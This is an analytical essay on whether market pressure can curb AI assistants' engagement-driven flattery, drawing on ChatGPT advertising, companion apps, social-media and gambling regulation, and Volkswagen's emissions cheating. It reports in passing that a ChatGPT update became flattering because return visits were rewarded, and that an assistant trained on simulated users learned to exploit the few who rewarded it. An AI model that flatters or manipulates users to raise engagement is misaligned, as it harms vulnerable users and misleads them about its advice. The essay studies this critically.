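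Ads then spread quickly. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which put ChatGPT's weekly audience at over 1.2 billion people. But only about 60,000 advertisers were active in early October, according to an estimate in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, which gives annualised ad revenue as $1 billion, compared with an initial forecast of $2.4 billion for the year. In the United States, 43.4 per cent of eligible users were seeing ads, according to data in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. OpenAI therefore has room to show more ads, and it has a reason to do so because revenue is below the forecast.

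OpenAI uses a language model it calls the orchestrator to choose the ads in ChatGPT, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The orchestrator infers from the conversation what the user may want to buy and writes a search query. The system then finds matching ads, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the best. It can also show no ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a user who asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may search for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two subjects.

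OpenAI says the orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answers. Outsiders have only the company's description to go on, and *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot audit answers for a slant towards a product. Even if the separation were perfect, OpenAI could show more ads by training the answering model to bring people back more often, without any advertiser influencing an answer.

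### Time spent and daily users

The promise about time spent bears most directly on manipulation that users enjoy. OpenAI's February post repeated the heading of the fifth principle but left out the sentence about time, which may mean nothing, since the January post did not expire. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, said in an interview for AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the company was not using ads to keep people on the platform longer.

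A company can keep that promise and still pursue other engagement metrics. Someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes every day spends less time on it than someone who talks to it for three hours on Sunday, but counts as a user on seven days instead of one. OpenAI's known internal goals concern the number of users. The October 2025 memo set out an increase in daily users, and the company also had a target of one billion weekly users by the end of that year, which it missed, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. A more useful ChatGPT would serve these goals as well as a more flattering one would.

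A company can be slow to adopt a measure that shortens use, as OpenAI was before ads arrived. After the month-long study in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, its safety researchers considered prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI introduced the prompts only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

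### Looser limits, and the people who predicted them

OpenAI has loosened several of its limits on advertising. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company began allowing some health and finance ads in August, and had by then changed its advertising rules four times since March. Digiday cites an estimate that financial companies' share of American spending on ChatGPT ads rose from 2 per cent in April to 13 per cent in September. Ads first appeared in a shaded box under a prominent "sponsored" label, but by October the box was gone and the label had moved to the side.

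AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that in November OpenAI removed a statement that ChatGPT chose product results independently and without influence from partnerships. The new text still says that product results are not ads. The article offers the "cynical take" that OpenAI is making room for paid influence, but gives no evidence that any partner has paid for a recommendation.

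OpenAI still says it keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own mental health, though it may allow them when the user is only reading about mental illness. Software has to tell the two apart among millions of requests a minute, and someone frightened by their own symptoms may phrase a question as a student would.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the tests began (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In her *New York Times* essay, reprinted by DT Next, she expected the first ads to follow the principles but later ones to break them, because advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". She wrote that people had confided in ChatGPT partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda, and that ads based on what they had shared could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She also believed that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users,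 "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering". She based this belief on published reports and her own inference, so it is weaker evidence than a first-hand account.

Hitzig does not object to all advertising. The best subscriptions cost $200 to $250 a month, and she worries about a technology that only the rich can afford. She suggests that businesses that replace skilled labour with AI could pay a surcharge to fund free access, or that an independent board could have binding authority over how conversations are used for ads.

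Security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author, a data scientist, worry more about the answers. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, they ask how a traveller could know whether an assistant recommended an airline because it was best or because the airline paid. They also think companies can compete on trust if they make commitments outsiders can verify.

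Anthropic has tried to compete this way. It says it will never run ads on Claude, and its Super Bowl commercials in February mocked the idea of a therapist who stops to advertise a dating site. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose by 11 per cent after the game. An expensive commercial would probably have attracted people whatever it said. Still, the episode suggests that a rival can gain users by pointing to a fault that people can see.

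Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude removes the motive to influence purchases but leaves the motive to win renewals. Customers would notice an ad at once, but they might enjoy a more flattering Claude without knowing that anything had changed. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That suggests the ads didn't annoy users, but the result would be the same if the ads had slanted answers in a way users never noticed.

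### Companion apps and the cost of leaving

Companion apps sell a relationship, so attachment is close to being the product. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) trace possible harms to commercial incentives and to training for engagement. The makers of the chatbot XiaoIce explicitly trained it this way. The paper distinguishes what a person wants now from what she wants to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit satisfies only the first desire. Human relationships end or fade, but a companion is always available, and users of the app Replika have described guilt at the thought of abandoning theirs. Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

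In *AI Companion Piece*, the blogger thezvi thinks that a kinder companion, one that encourages a lonely man to go out and make friends, could build a good reputation and compete with "maximally extractive" rivals. The piece includes a reply from the writer Byrne Hobart, who predicts that people would leave it for "the one who loves them just the way they are". A monthly fee makes Hobart's prediction more likely, because the company may lose a customer if its companion helps the man find friends. A fixed price for a course of help, or payment by a health service, would remove that penalty.

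Attachment also makes it harder for people to leave once they recognise a problem. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them said that no newer model understood them the way GPT-4o did. If one of these users realises that her assistant has been flattering her, leaving it means giving up something that feels like a friend. OpenAI retired the model despite protests, so attached users do not always get their way.

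Memory makes it harder for ordinary users to leave. After a year, an assistant may have information about a user's job, health and family that a rival would lack. thezvi doubts that this history ties people to an assistant as tightly as friends tie them to social media, since good alternatives exist and anyone can start again. He is less confident about future assistants whose information about a user is spread through the model instead of stored in a list she could copy. OpenAI's reported difficulty in keeping subscribers suggests that most people can still leave.

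Leaving an assistant is probably hardest for people who use it for personal matters, the same people flattery affects most. The assistant's memory also distorts their comparisons with rivals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement, so an assistant that knows a user may agree with her more than a new one would. If she tries a rival, she may take its franker reply as a sign that it doesn't understand her situation.

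### When competition among biased advisers works

A mathematical result from 2025 offers the best theoretical case that competition can protect users even if no company shares their interests. In the current version, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, describe a user who has to choose an action without knowing all the facts, and several AI providers that know things she does not. Each provider has its own utility function, which gives a score to every combination of her action and the facts. The main assumption is that her utility function is close to some weighted mixture of theirs:

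u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c

Here a is her action, y is the state of the world, u is her utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, the weights w are never negative, and c is a constant. No single provider's utility has to resemble hers.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to the patient and drug B 0.5, and each company adds 0.2 for its own drug. Company A scores the drugs 0.8 and 0.5, and company B scores them 0.6 and 0.7. The averages, 0.7 and 0.6, are each 0.1 above the true value, so the two biases cancel out when the doctor compares the drugs.

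Suppose company B's assistant hides the evidence and the doctor prescribes drug B. Company A would gain by showing her the evidence, so this cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which no provider can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In more complicated cases too, if the user is doing worse than she would with full information, the mixture of the providers' scores is also lower than it could be, so at least one provider would gain by informing her.

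This argument requires that a single assistant could tell the user enough to make the best choice. Collina and colleagues also prove versions with weaker requirements. In one, the user reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the better action. In another, she evaluates all the assistants and uses only the one that serves her best. The researchers also tested the main assumption on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls. In each case, a mixture of models matched the human or simulated human views substantially better than any single model.

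Flattery is a harder case because the companies' biases may all point the same way, and then a variety of business models matters more than the number of companies. Suppose frank advice about a café is worth 0.6 to the owner and encouragement 0.4, but every company adds 0.3 for encouragement because it brings her back. Each company then scores encouragement at 0.7 and frankness at 0.6, so every mixture of their scores favours encouragement, even with ten more companies that have the same business model. Now suppose one company instead gains 0.3 from frankness, perhaps because its business customers dislike empty praise. It would score frankness at 0.9 and encouragement at 0.4. Averaging its scores with those of one flattering company gives 0.75 for frankness and 0.55 for encouragement. Both are 0.15 above the owner's values, so frankness ranks first, as it does for her.

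The owner must also recognise her own interests. In the main version of the model, she knows how each assistant will behave in conversation and responds in the best possible way, so she knows which ones flatter. In the version where she picks a single assistant, she ranks them by how well their advice would serve her. If she instead ranks them by how good the advice makes her feel, the companies will compete to make her feel good. The version that allows for mistakes doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the user still chooses better actions more often than worse ones, whereas a flattered user may consistently prefer the worse ones.

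The model also leaves out income that companies earn from the conversation itself, since each provider's score depends only on the user's final action and the facts. A subscription or an ad can pay the company whether or not the café owner ever opens her café. The theorem therefore fits the doctor much better than the café owner. A doctor treats many patients, can see which of them recover and has professional reasons to consult more than one source.

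## Whether backlash corrected social media and gambling

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, and gambling companies earn theirs from what customers lose. For years, critics have accused both of harming people who keep coming back, so their history shows which kinds of pressure change such products and how quickly.

### Why unhappy users stay

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and used Facebook about a fifth less after the experiment ended. Yet the median participant had wanted about $100 to give it up for a month.

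One reason people keep using something that makes them slightly worse off is weak self-control, an example of an internality. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. Another reason is that leaving alone is different from everyone leaving together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this difference in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how much each student would value having everyone deactivate, themselves included.

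| Platform | Payment needed to leave alone | Value of everyone leaving |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | Would pay $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | Would pay $10 |

The average TikTok user in the study would have needed $59 to quit, but would also have paid $28 for the app to disappear from campus. These are averages, and many students did value the apps. A student who quits alone misses what her friends are doing on the app, a loss she would avoid if everyone quit. A company that looks only at how many users return can't tell these reluctant users from happy ones. Market correction fails here at its last step, when users would leave, because even those who know what is wrong have a good reason to stay.

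The students' answers covered only one month at one stage of life, and some students may have enjoyed condemning an app they would have missed. But real money was at stake, which makes their answers more credible than ordinary survey answers.

### What Facebook did with its own findings

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that started conversations among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site, and said that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. Few companies choose to lose that much use, but Facebook had another motive. According to Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article on leaked company documents, staff were worried that people were commenting and posting less.

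The new ranking scored each post by the responses Facebook expected it to get. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other. A holiday photo expected to get 100 likes would therefore score 100 points, and a political insult expected to provoke four long replies would score 120. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had become more negative because negative posts now reached more people.

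Facebook's response depended on how much a fix would reduce user activity. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the *Washington Post* that in September 2020 the company stopped giving the angry emoji any weight when ranking posts. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. But the change came about three years after an employee first warned that rewarding anger would cause trouble.

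Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the *New York Times* that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to show fewer of the bad ones. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits. It gave more weight to how often users came back than to what they had said was bad for the world.

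These documents became public because unhappy employees leaked them, so they probably overstate how often Facebook put usage ahead of reducing harm. They do show that Facebook knew about the harm, because its researchers had found it and tested a remedy.

### The advertisers' boycott

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in the Stop Hate for Profit campaign. Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, and the largest 100 supplied only 16 per cent of its revenue in the preceding quarter. Revenue in the first three weeks of July was about 10 per cent higher than a year earlier, almost the same growth rate as in the previous three months. In the July to September quarter it rose by 22 per cent to $21.5 billion. The pandemic was moving shops online at the time, so Facebook might have grown faster without the boycott.

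Facebook changed its product anyway. It began labelling rule-breaking posts that it left up because they were newsworthy, tightened its rules on hateful advertisements, and banned Holocaust denial that October. By its own count, hate speech fell from 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 to 3 a year later. The improvement was probably real, but advertisers deserve only part of the credit because the company had been improving its detection software before the boycott.

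Advertisers had a reason to object to hate speech because their brands appeared beside it, but not to autoplay or endless feeds, which show people more ads. No comparable group of advertisers has boycotted a platform for being too hard to stop using.

### The 2021 disclosures

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents supplied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. In one internal study, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that it had asked about 12 problems, and that for every problem except body image, more struggling girls said Instagram helped them than said it harmed them.

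Within two weeks the company paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, and in December it introduced reminders to take a break. Users mostly stayed. The number of people using Facebook each day fell slightly at the end of 2021 and recovered in the following quarter. The company lost about a quarter of its market value in one day in February 2022, but investors were reacting to a weak revenue forecast, Apple's new privacy rules and competition from TikTok.

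The disclosures mattered more to public officials. Nearly every U.S. state attorney general joined an investigation of the industry that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. Most of them sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023.

### The American trials of 2026

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore sued over the design of the apps, including autoplay and infinite scroll, and argued that the companies had failed to warn people about the risks.

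The first Los Angeles case to reach a jury ended on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively as a small child and suffered depression and anxiety. Jurors blamed Meta and Google's YouTube and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta was responsible for 70 per cent. One juror said that they wanted the companies "to feel it" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*,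 2026, covers the later appeal).

In New Mexico's case against Meta, a Santa Fe jury found on 24 March that the company had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for teenagers' mental health and to limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours of use a month.

The largest agreement came eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. On 26 August Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, whose offices had joined forces across party lines. Under the terms published by the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Facebook and Instagram must

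- stop under-18s after two hours a day in total, and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees otherwise
- silence most notifications at night and during school hours
- hide the number of likes from teenagers
- offer teenagers a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- accept an independent auditor.

Meta (2026) adds that teenagers will be able to switch off autoplay and will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a detailed reading of the court documents, gives December 2026 as the deadline for the prompts and late February 2027 for most other changes. It also notes that the limit does not cover messaging or videos of 22 minutes or longer, which gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos. Adults get none of the protections, although the experiments on self-control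 and on leaving Facebook studied adults.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. It will pay at most $17.2 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general, who refused to sign, called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Losing teenagers' time may cost Meta more than the payments. Meta also had reason to fear the trial, where four states were seeking about $200 billion. "Meta wouldn't settle unless it sees the writing on the wall", said Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford University, in Entrepreneur's *How Meta’s $17.1 Billion Settlement Will Change Social Media*.

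Part of the agreement addresses the problem that stopped firms from improving alone. Meta argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The settlement therefore becomes stricter, with a daily limit of one hour per app, if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. Meta must then pay about $5 billion that it otherwise keeps, provided the richest of the three make matching payments. This gives the states a strong reason to pursue the rivals. The campaign group EPIC called Meta's new commitments an improvement but noted that about 30 per cent of the money is not guaranteed.

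A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled with two teenagers, one days before the trial and the other during jury selection, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). Meta paid the two teenagers a total of $7 million, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, which also reports about 9,800 pending cases. If each settled for $3.5 million, the total would be about $34 billion, though many are weaker claims and about 2,000 come from school districts, which could win more. Settlements compensate plaintiffs but keep evidence from juries. Snap's settlement spared its chief executive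 from testifying, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*.

Investors have reacted calmly to Meta's legal losses. On 21 October, Meta reported that legal costs had cut its third-quarter operating income by 37 per cent, to $13 billion. The same day, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading statements on privacy and hate speech. Its shares rose by about 4 per cent in after-hours trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Revenue had beaten forecasts, and investors may have expected an appeal to reduce the penalty. New Mexico's lawyers had asked for up to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price, as Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion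 for deceiving users* reports.

### European action on addictive features

The European Union can act before anybody sues. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The fastest correction in either industry came under this law. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings that month. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and by August had made a binding promise not to bring them back. The feature was new, few people depended on it, and TikTok could remove it without changing its main product.

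Features central to the business have lasted longer. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law by encouraging compulsive use. It made similar findings against Instagram and Facebook in July. A TikTok spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the largest possible fine would be about $11 billion.

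On 6 November, the Commission issued a further preliminary finding on the "rabbit hole" effect, in which TikTok's For You feed shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to someone who lingers on them. The Commission considers TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective and wants the feed redesigned (Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) identifies two failures in the finding, a failure to assess the risk and a failure to reduce it. The distinction matters when users are satisfied, because a company can breach the duty to assess risk before anyone has complained. None of these findings is final, and TikTok disputes them all.

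### How strong the evidence of harm is

Some research supports the companies' defence that science has not settled the matter. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research for its report *Social Media and Adolescent Health* and did not find enough evidence that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

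Other studies do find harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Allcott and colleagues later paid more than 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and others for one. Six weeks away improved emotional well-being by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, both smaller effects than in the 2018 experiment.

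A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few users. If 2 per cent of users became worse off by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.04 standard deviations. The same average could come from a trivial effect on everyone. The jury in Los Angeles had to decide only whether one woman had suffered harm, a different question from the one the National Academies asked.

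### Where gambling companies' money comes from

Gambling companies can see the harm in their own accounts. Most people who gamble lose small sums, and many enjoy it. The *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, from Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, found that 41 per cent of those who had gambled in the past year felt positive about it and 21 per cent felt negative. It also estimated that about 2.5 per cent of adults have serious gambling problems. That is several times higher than earlier health surveys found, and researchers disagree about which method is better.

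A House of Lords committee concluded in *Gambling Harm: Time for Action* (2020) that 60 per cent of the gambling industry's profits came from the 5 per cent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. Such estimates depend on how researchers define risk, and some people who lose heavily are rich rather than addicted. But a company that lost its problem and at-risk gamblers would lose far more than 5 per cent of its profit.

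Gambling firms ran VIP schemes that gave their biggest losers bonuses, free tickets and a personal account manager. The *Guardian* (Davies, 2020) reported from Gambling Commission data that one company took 83 per cent of its deposits from the 2 per cent of customers in its scheme. If 1,000 customers deposited £100,000 in those proportions, the 20 VIPs would deposit £4,150 each and the other 980 about £17 each. One VIP deposits as much as roughly 240 ordinary customers, so the firm has a strong incentive to call her when she stops playing.

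Firms cut the number of people in VIP schemes by about 70 per cent. They made much of this reduction themselves, but after the Commission had threatened action. From October 2020 they also had to check that customers could afford their losses before making them VIPs, and to hold a named senior executive accountable for the scheme.

### What the industry did voluntarily

Voluntary reforms by Britain's gambling industry have had mixed results. In 2014 bookmakers adopted a code that let people limit the time and money they spent on betting terminals. The research institute NatCen evaluated the code and detected no effect on how people played. People set a limit only if they expect to lose control, and the players most at risk may be the least likely to expect that.

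A voluntary ban on betting advertisements during live sport before 9 p.m. began in August 2019, and the industry reported that children saw 97 per cent fewer of these advertisements during matches. But the ban did not cover shirts, pitch-side boards or social media. Researchers at the University of Bristol counted nearly 11,000 gambling messages across broadcasts and social media during the opening weekend of the 2023 Premier League season, and about 29,000 a year later.

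In 2018 the gambling industry launched GAMSTOP, a national scheme through which people can bar themselves from gambling websites. The scheme was useful, but self-excluded gamblers could still use any site that had not joined. The Gambling Commission closed this gap in March 2020 by making membership compulsory.

### Britain's stake limits

Fixed-odds betting terminals are touch-screen machines in betting shops that offer games such as roulette. They appeared in the early 2000s, and players could stake £100 every 20 seconds, or £18,000 an hour. On a roulette wheel with one zero, the house keeps an average of 2.7 per cent of each stake, so a person who played at the maximum lost about £490 an hour on average. National surveys in 2015 and 2016 found that more than a tenth of those who played machines in betting shops were problem gamblers.

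The government first tried a mild measure. From April 2015, anyone who wanted to stake more than £50 had to open an account or ask the staff. The culture department's evaluation found that people largely shifted to stakes just under £50, and there were signs that they played for longer.

Campaigners, members of Parliament from several parties and the families of people who had killed themselves pressed for a much lower limit. In May 2018 the government agreed to a £2 maximum stake. When it tried to delay the change until October 2019, the responsible minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned, and the government gave way. The new limit took effect on 1 April 2019. A player staking the maximum could then bet only £360 an hour and would lose about £10 on average, 98 per cent less than before.

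Gambling Commission statistics show that takings from all gambling machines in Britain fell by about a fifth in the following year, from about £2.8 billion to £2.2 billion. Bookmakers lost revenue, and William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. Some players probably moved to other games or to their phones, so gambling probably fell by less than machine takings did. There was no comparison group, and the pandemic closed the shops in March 2020, before anyone could measure the longer-term effect on problem gambling.

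Online slots had no legal maximum stake when Britain cut the maximum on fixed-odds betting terminals. Britain introduced a limit of £5 a spin for online slots on 9 April 2025, and a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 that May. Because spins can be 2.5 seconds apart, a player at the £5 limit can stake £7,200 an hour. If the house keeps 4 per cent, the player loses £288 an hour on average, nearly 30 times the figure for the terminals after the cut.

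Takings from online slots kept growing after the £5 limit on stakes per spin began in April 2025. In the first three months, the Commission's figures from large operators were more than a tenth higher than a year earlier. Most people stake far less than £5, so the limit could protect the biggest losers without reducing the total much. Alternatively, those losers may now be playing longer. Total takings can't show which is happening, just as the average approval in an A/B test hides what happens to a vulnerable minority. To know whether the limit worked, the Commission would need to follow the accounts that staked more than £5 a spin before it began.

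### Which pressure worked, and how long it took

| Fault | What produced the change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's extra weight for angry reactions | Staff research, once a test showed no loss of use | About 3 years from the first warning |
| Hate speech on Facebook | Advertisers, press and better software | Large fall within a year of the boycott |
| TikTok Lite's rewards for watching | European Commission | About 4 months |
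| Features that keep teenagers on Instagram | State lawsuits | More than 5 years from the start of the investigation |
| VIP schemes for heavy gamblers | Regulator's threats, then rules | About a year from the regulator's challenge |
| £100 stakes on betting terminals | Campaigners and legislation | About 17 years after the terminals appeared |
| Unlimited stakes on online slots | Legislation | 6 years after the terminal limit |

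Users did not bring about any of these changes just by leaving or complaining. The press and leakers often made a fault public, but companies responded with only small or cheap changes unless someone with legal power then took action. Advertisers obtained a change in the one case where the fault embarrassed them.

The table includes only cases that became scandals, so the comparison favours law over the market. Companies may have dropped many harmful features early because users disliked them, and those decisions leave no public trace. Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, nearly two years before it settled, and 54 million were active by April 2025. But dozens of states were already suing Meta when it introduced them, so the accounts cannot show what it would have done without the lawsuits.

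Courts and legislators also make mistakes. Laws can be too weak, as the £50 rule was, or can restrict something most people enjoy harmlessly. The stake limits are meant to avoid the second problem by affecting only the highest bets. The Meta settlement avoids it by covering only minors, whose choices the law already restricts, but this does not help adults who would like Instagram to be less compelling.

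### How far assistants resemble these industries

| Feature | Social media | Gambling | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people stay | Their friends are there | Habit and the hope of winning | Usefulness, stored history and sometimes attachment |
| Who pays | Advertisers | The customers who lose | Subscribers, advertisers and businesses |
| Who suffers most | Disputed, perhaps a minority of teenagers | A small group of heavy losers | Probably a vulnerable minority, of unknown size |
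| What company records show | Hours of use | Every pound lost | The conversation, but rarely what the user did next |
| What a rule can limit | Autoplay, notifications, hours | The stake | Hours and reminders, but hardly the wording of advice |

AI companies most resemble social media companies in how they choose product changes. Facebook's ranking rewarded whatever people responded to, and training a model on thumbs-up clicks does much the same. Facebook weakened a fix because it led people to visit less often, and OpenAI's flattering update scored well on a similar measure, how often people returned.

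Gambling is a closer parallel than social media for manipulation concentrated on a few users. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to exploit the 2 per cent who rewarded it, much as a bookmaker cultivated its 2 per cent of VIPs. The parallel is weaker for assistants sold for a flat monthly fee, because the fee does not rise with a user's dependence, and stronger for those that carry advertising.

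In some ways, AI assistants are easier to correct than social media or gambling. A user can leave ChatGPT without losing touch with her friends, so the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students should be weaker, though it could return if employers or classmates come to expect everyone to use an assistant. Assistants also have business customers with a reason to punish errors, while Instagram has no equivalent group paying it to be less absorbing. A company can withdraw a bad model in a day, as OpenAI did, while bookmakers had to change terminals in thousands of shops.

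The corrections that worked would be hard to apply to sycophancy because they relied on simple measurements. An inspector can check that a machine refuses a £3 stake, and an auditor can check that Instagram stops a 15-year-old after two hours. Nobody can yet write a comparable limit on a chatbot telling a café owner what she hopes to hear, and automatic detectors of sycophancy are still too unreliable to enforce one. A time limit on chatbots would be easy to enforce, but one short conversation can be enough to persuade someone to sign a lease.

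AI products also change faster than the law can respond. Autoplay and roulette had changed little between the first complaints and the time the law reached them. ChatGPT went from GPT-4o to GPT-6 between April 2025 and September 2026, and an AI company could replace its model many times in the five years that the attorneys general needed to change Instagram. By then the evidence would concern an assistant that nobody still used, and the company could truthfully say that it had changed.

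## Who detects harm that users do not report

Customers did not force social media and gambling companies to change just by leaving or complaining, and contented users of an AI assistant are even less likely to try. Someone else has to notice the harm and make it public. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a useful example because outsiders caught it even though customers had nothing to complain about.

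### The testers who caught Volkswagen

Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* explains that Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut the exhaust gases during them. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Drivers could not see these gases, and their cars had passed the official tests.

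The people who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating were hoping to show that diesel was clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, wanted to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible. In November 2012 it asked for bids to test diesel cars sold in the United States, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University. The centre's engineers tested three cars between March and May 2013. They fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW for a drive from San Diego to Seattle, Fortune (2015) reported. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today (2015).

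The engineers delivered their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's staff admitted the deception to California's regulator in September 2015. A team of five did the study for $50,000, according to Morgan (2015) in *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*. Volkswagen faced a recall of 11 million cars, and its chief executive resigned.

The testers had advantages that nobody testing an AI assistant has. The law had already set a limit on emissions, so they could measure whether a car exceeded it. The fault was also in every car of the type, so testing two Volkswagens was enough to find it. Even then, the company took more than a year to admit what it had done, and it did so to a regulator.

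### Who exposes corporate fraud

Volkswagen's testers were unusual, but outsiders often expose corporate misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It concludes that detection depends less on investors, auditors and the financial regulator than on a mix of others, including employees, journalists and industry regulators.

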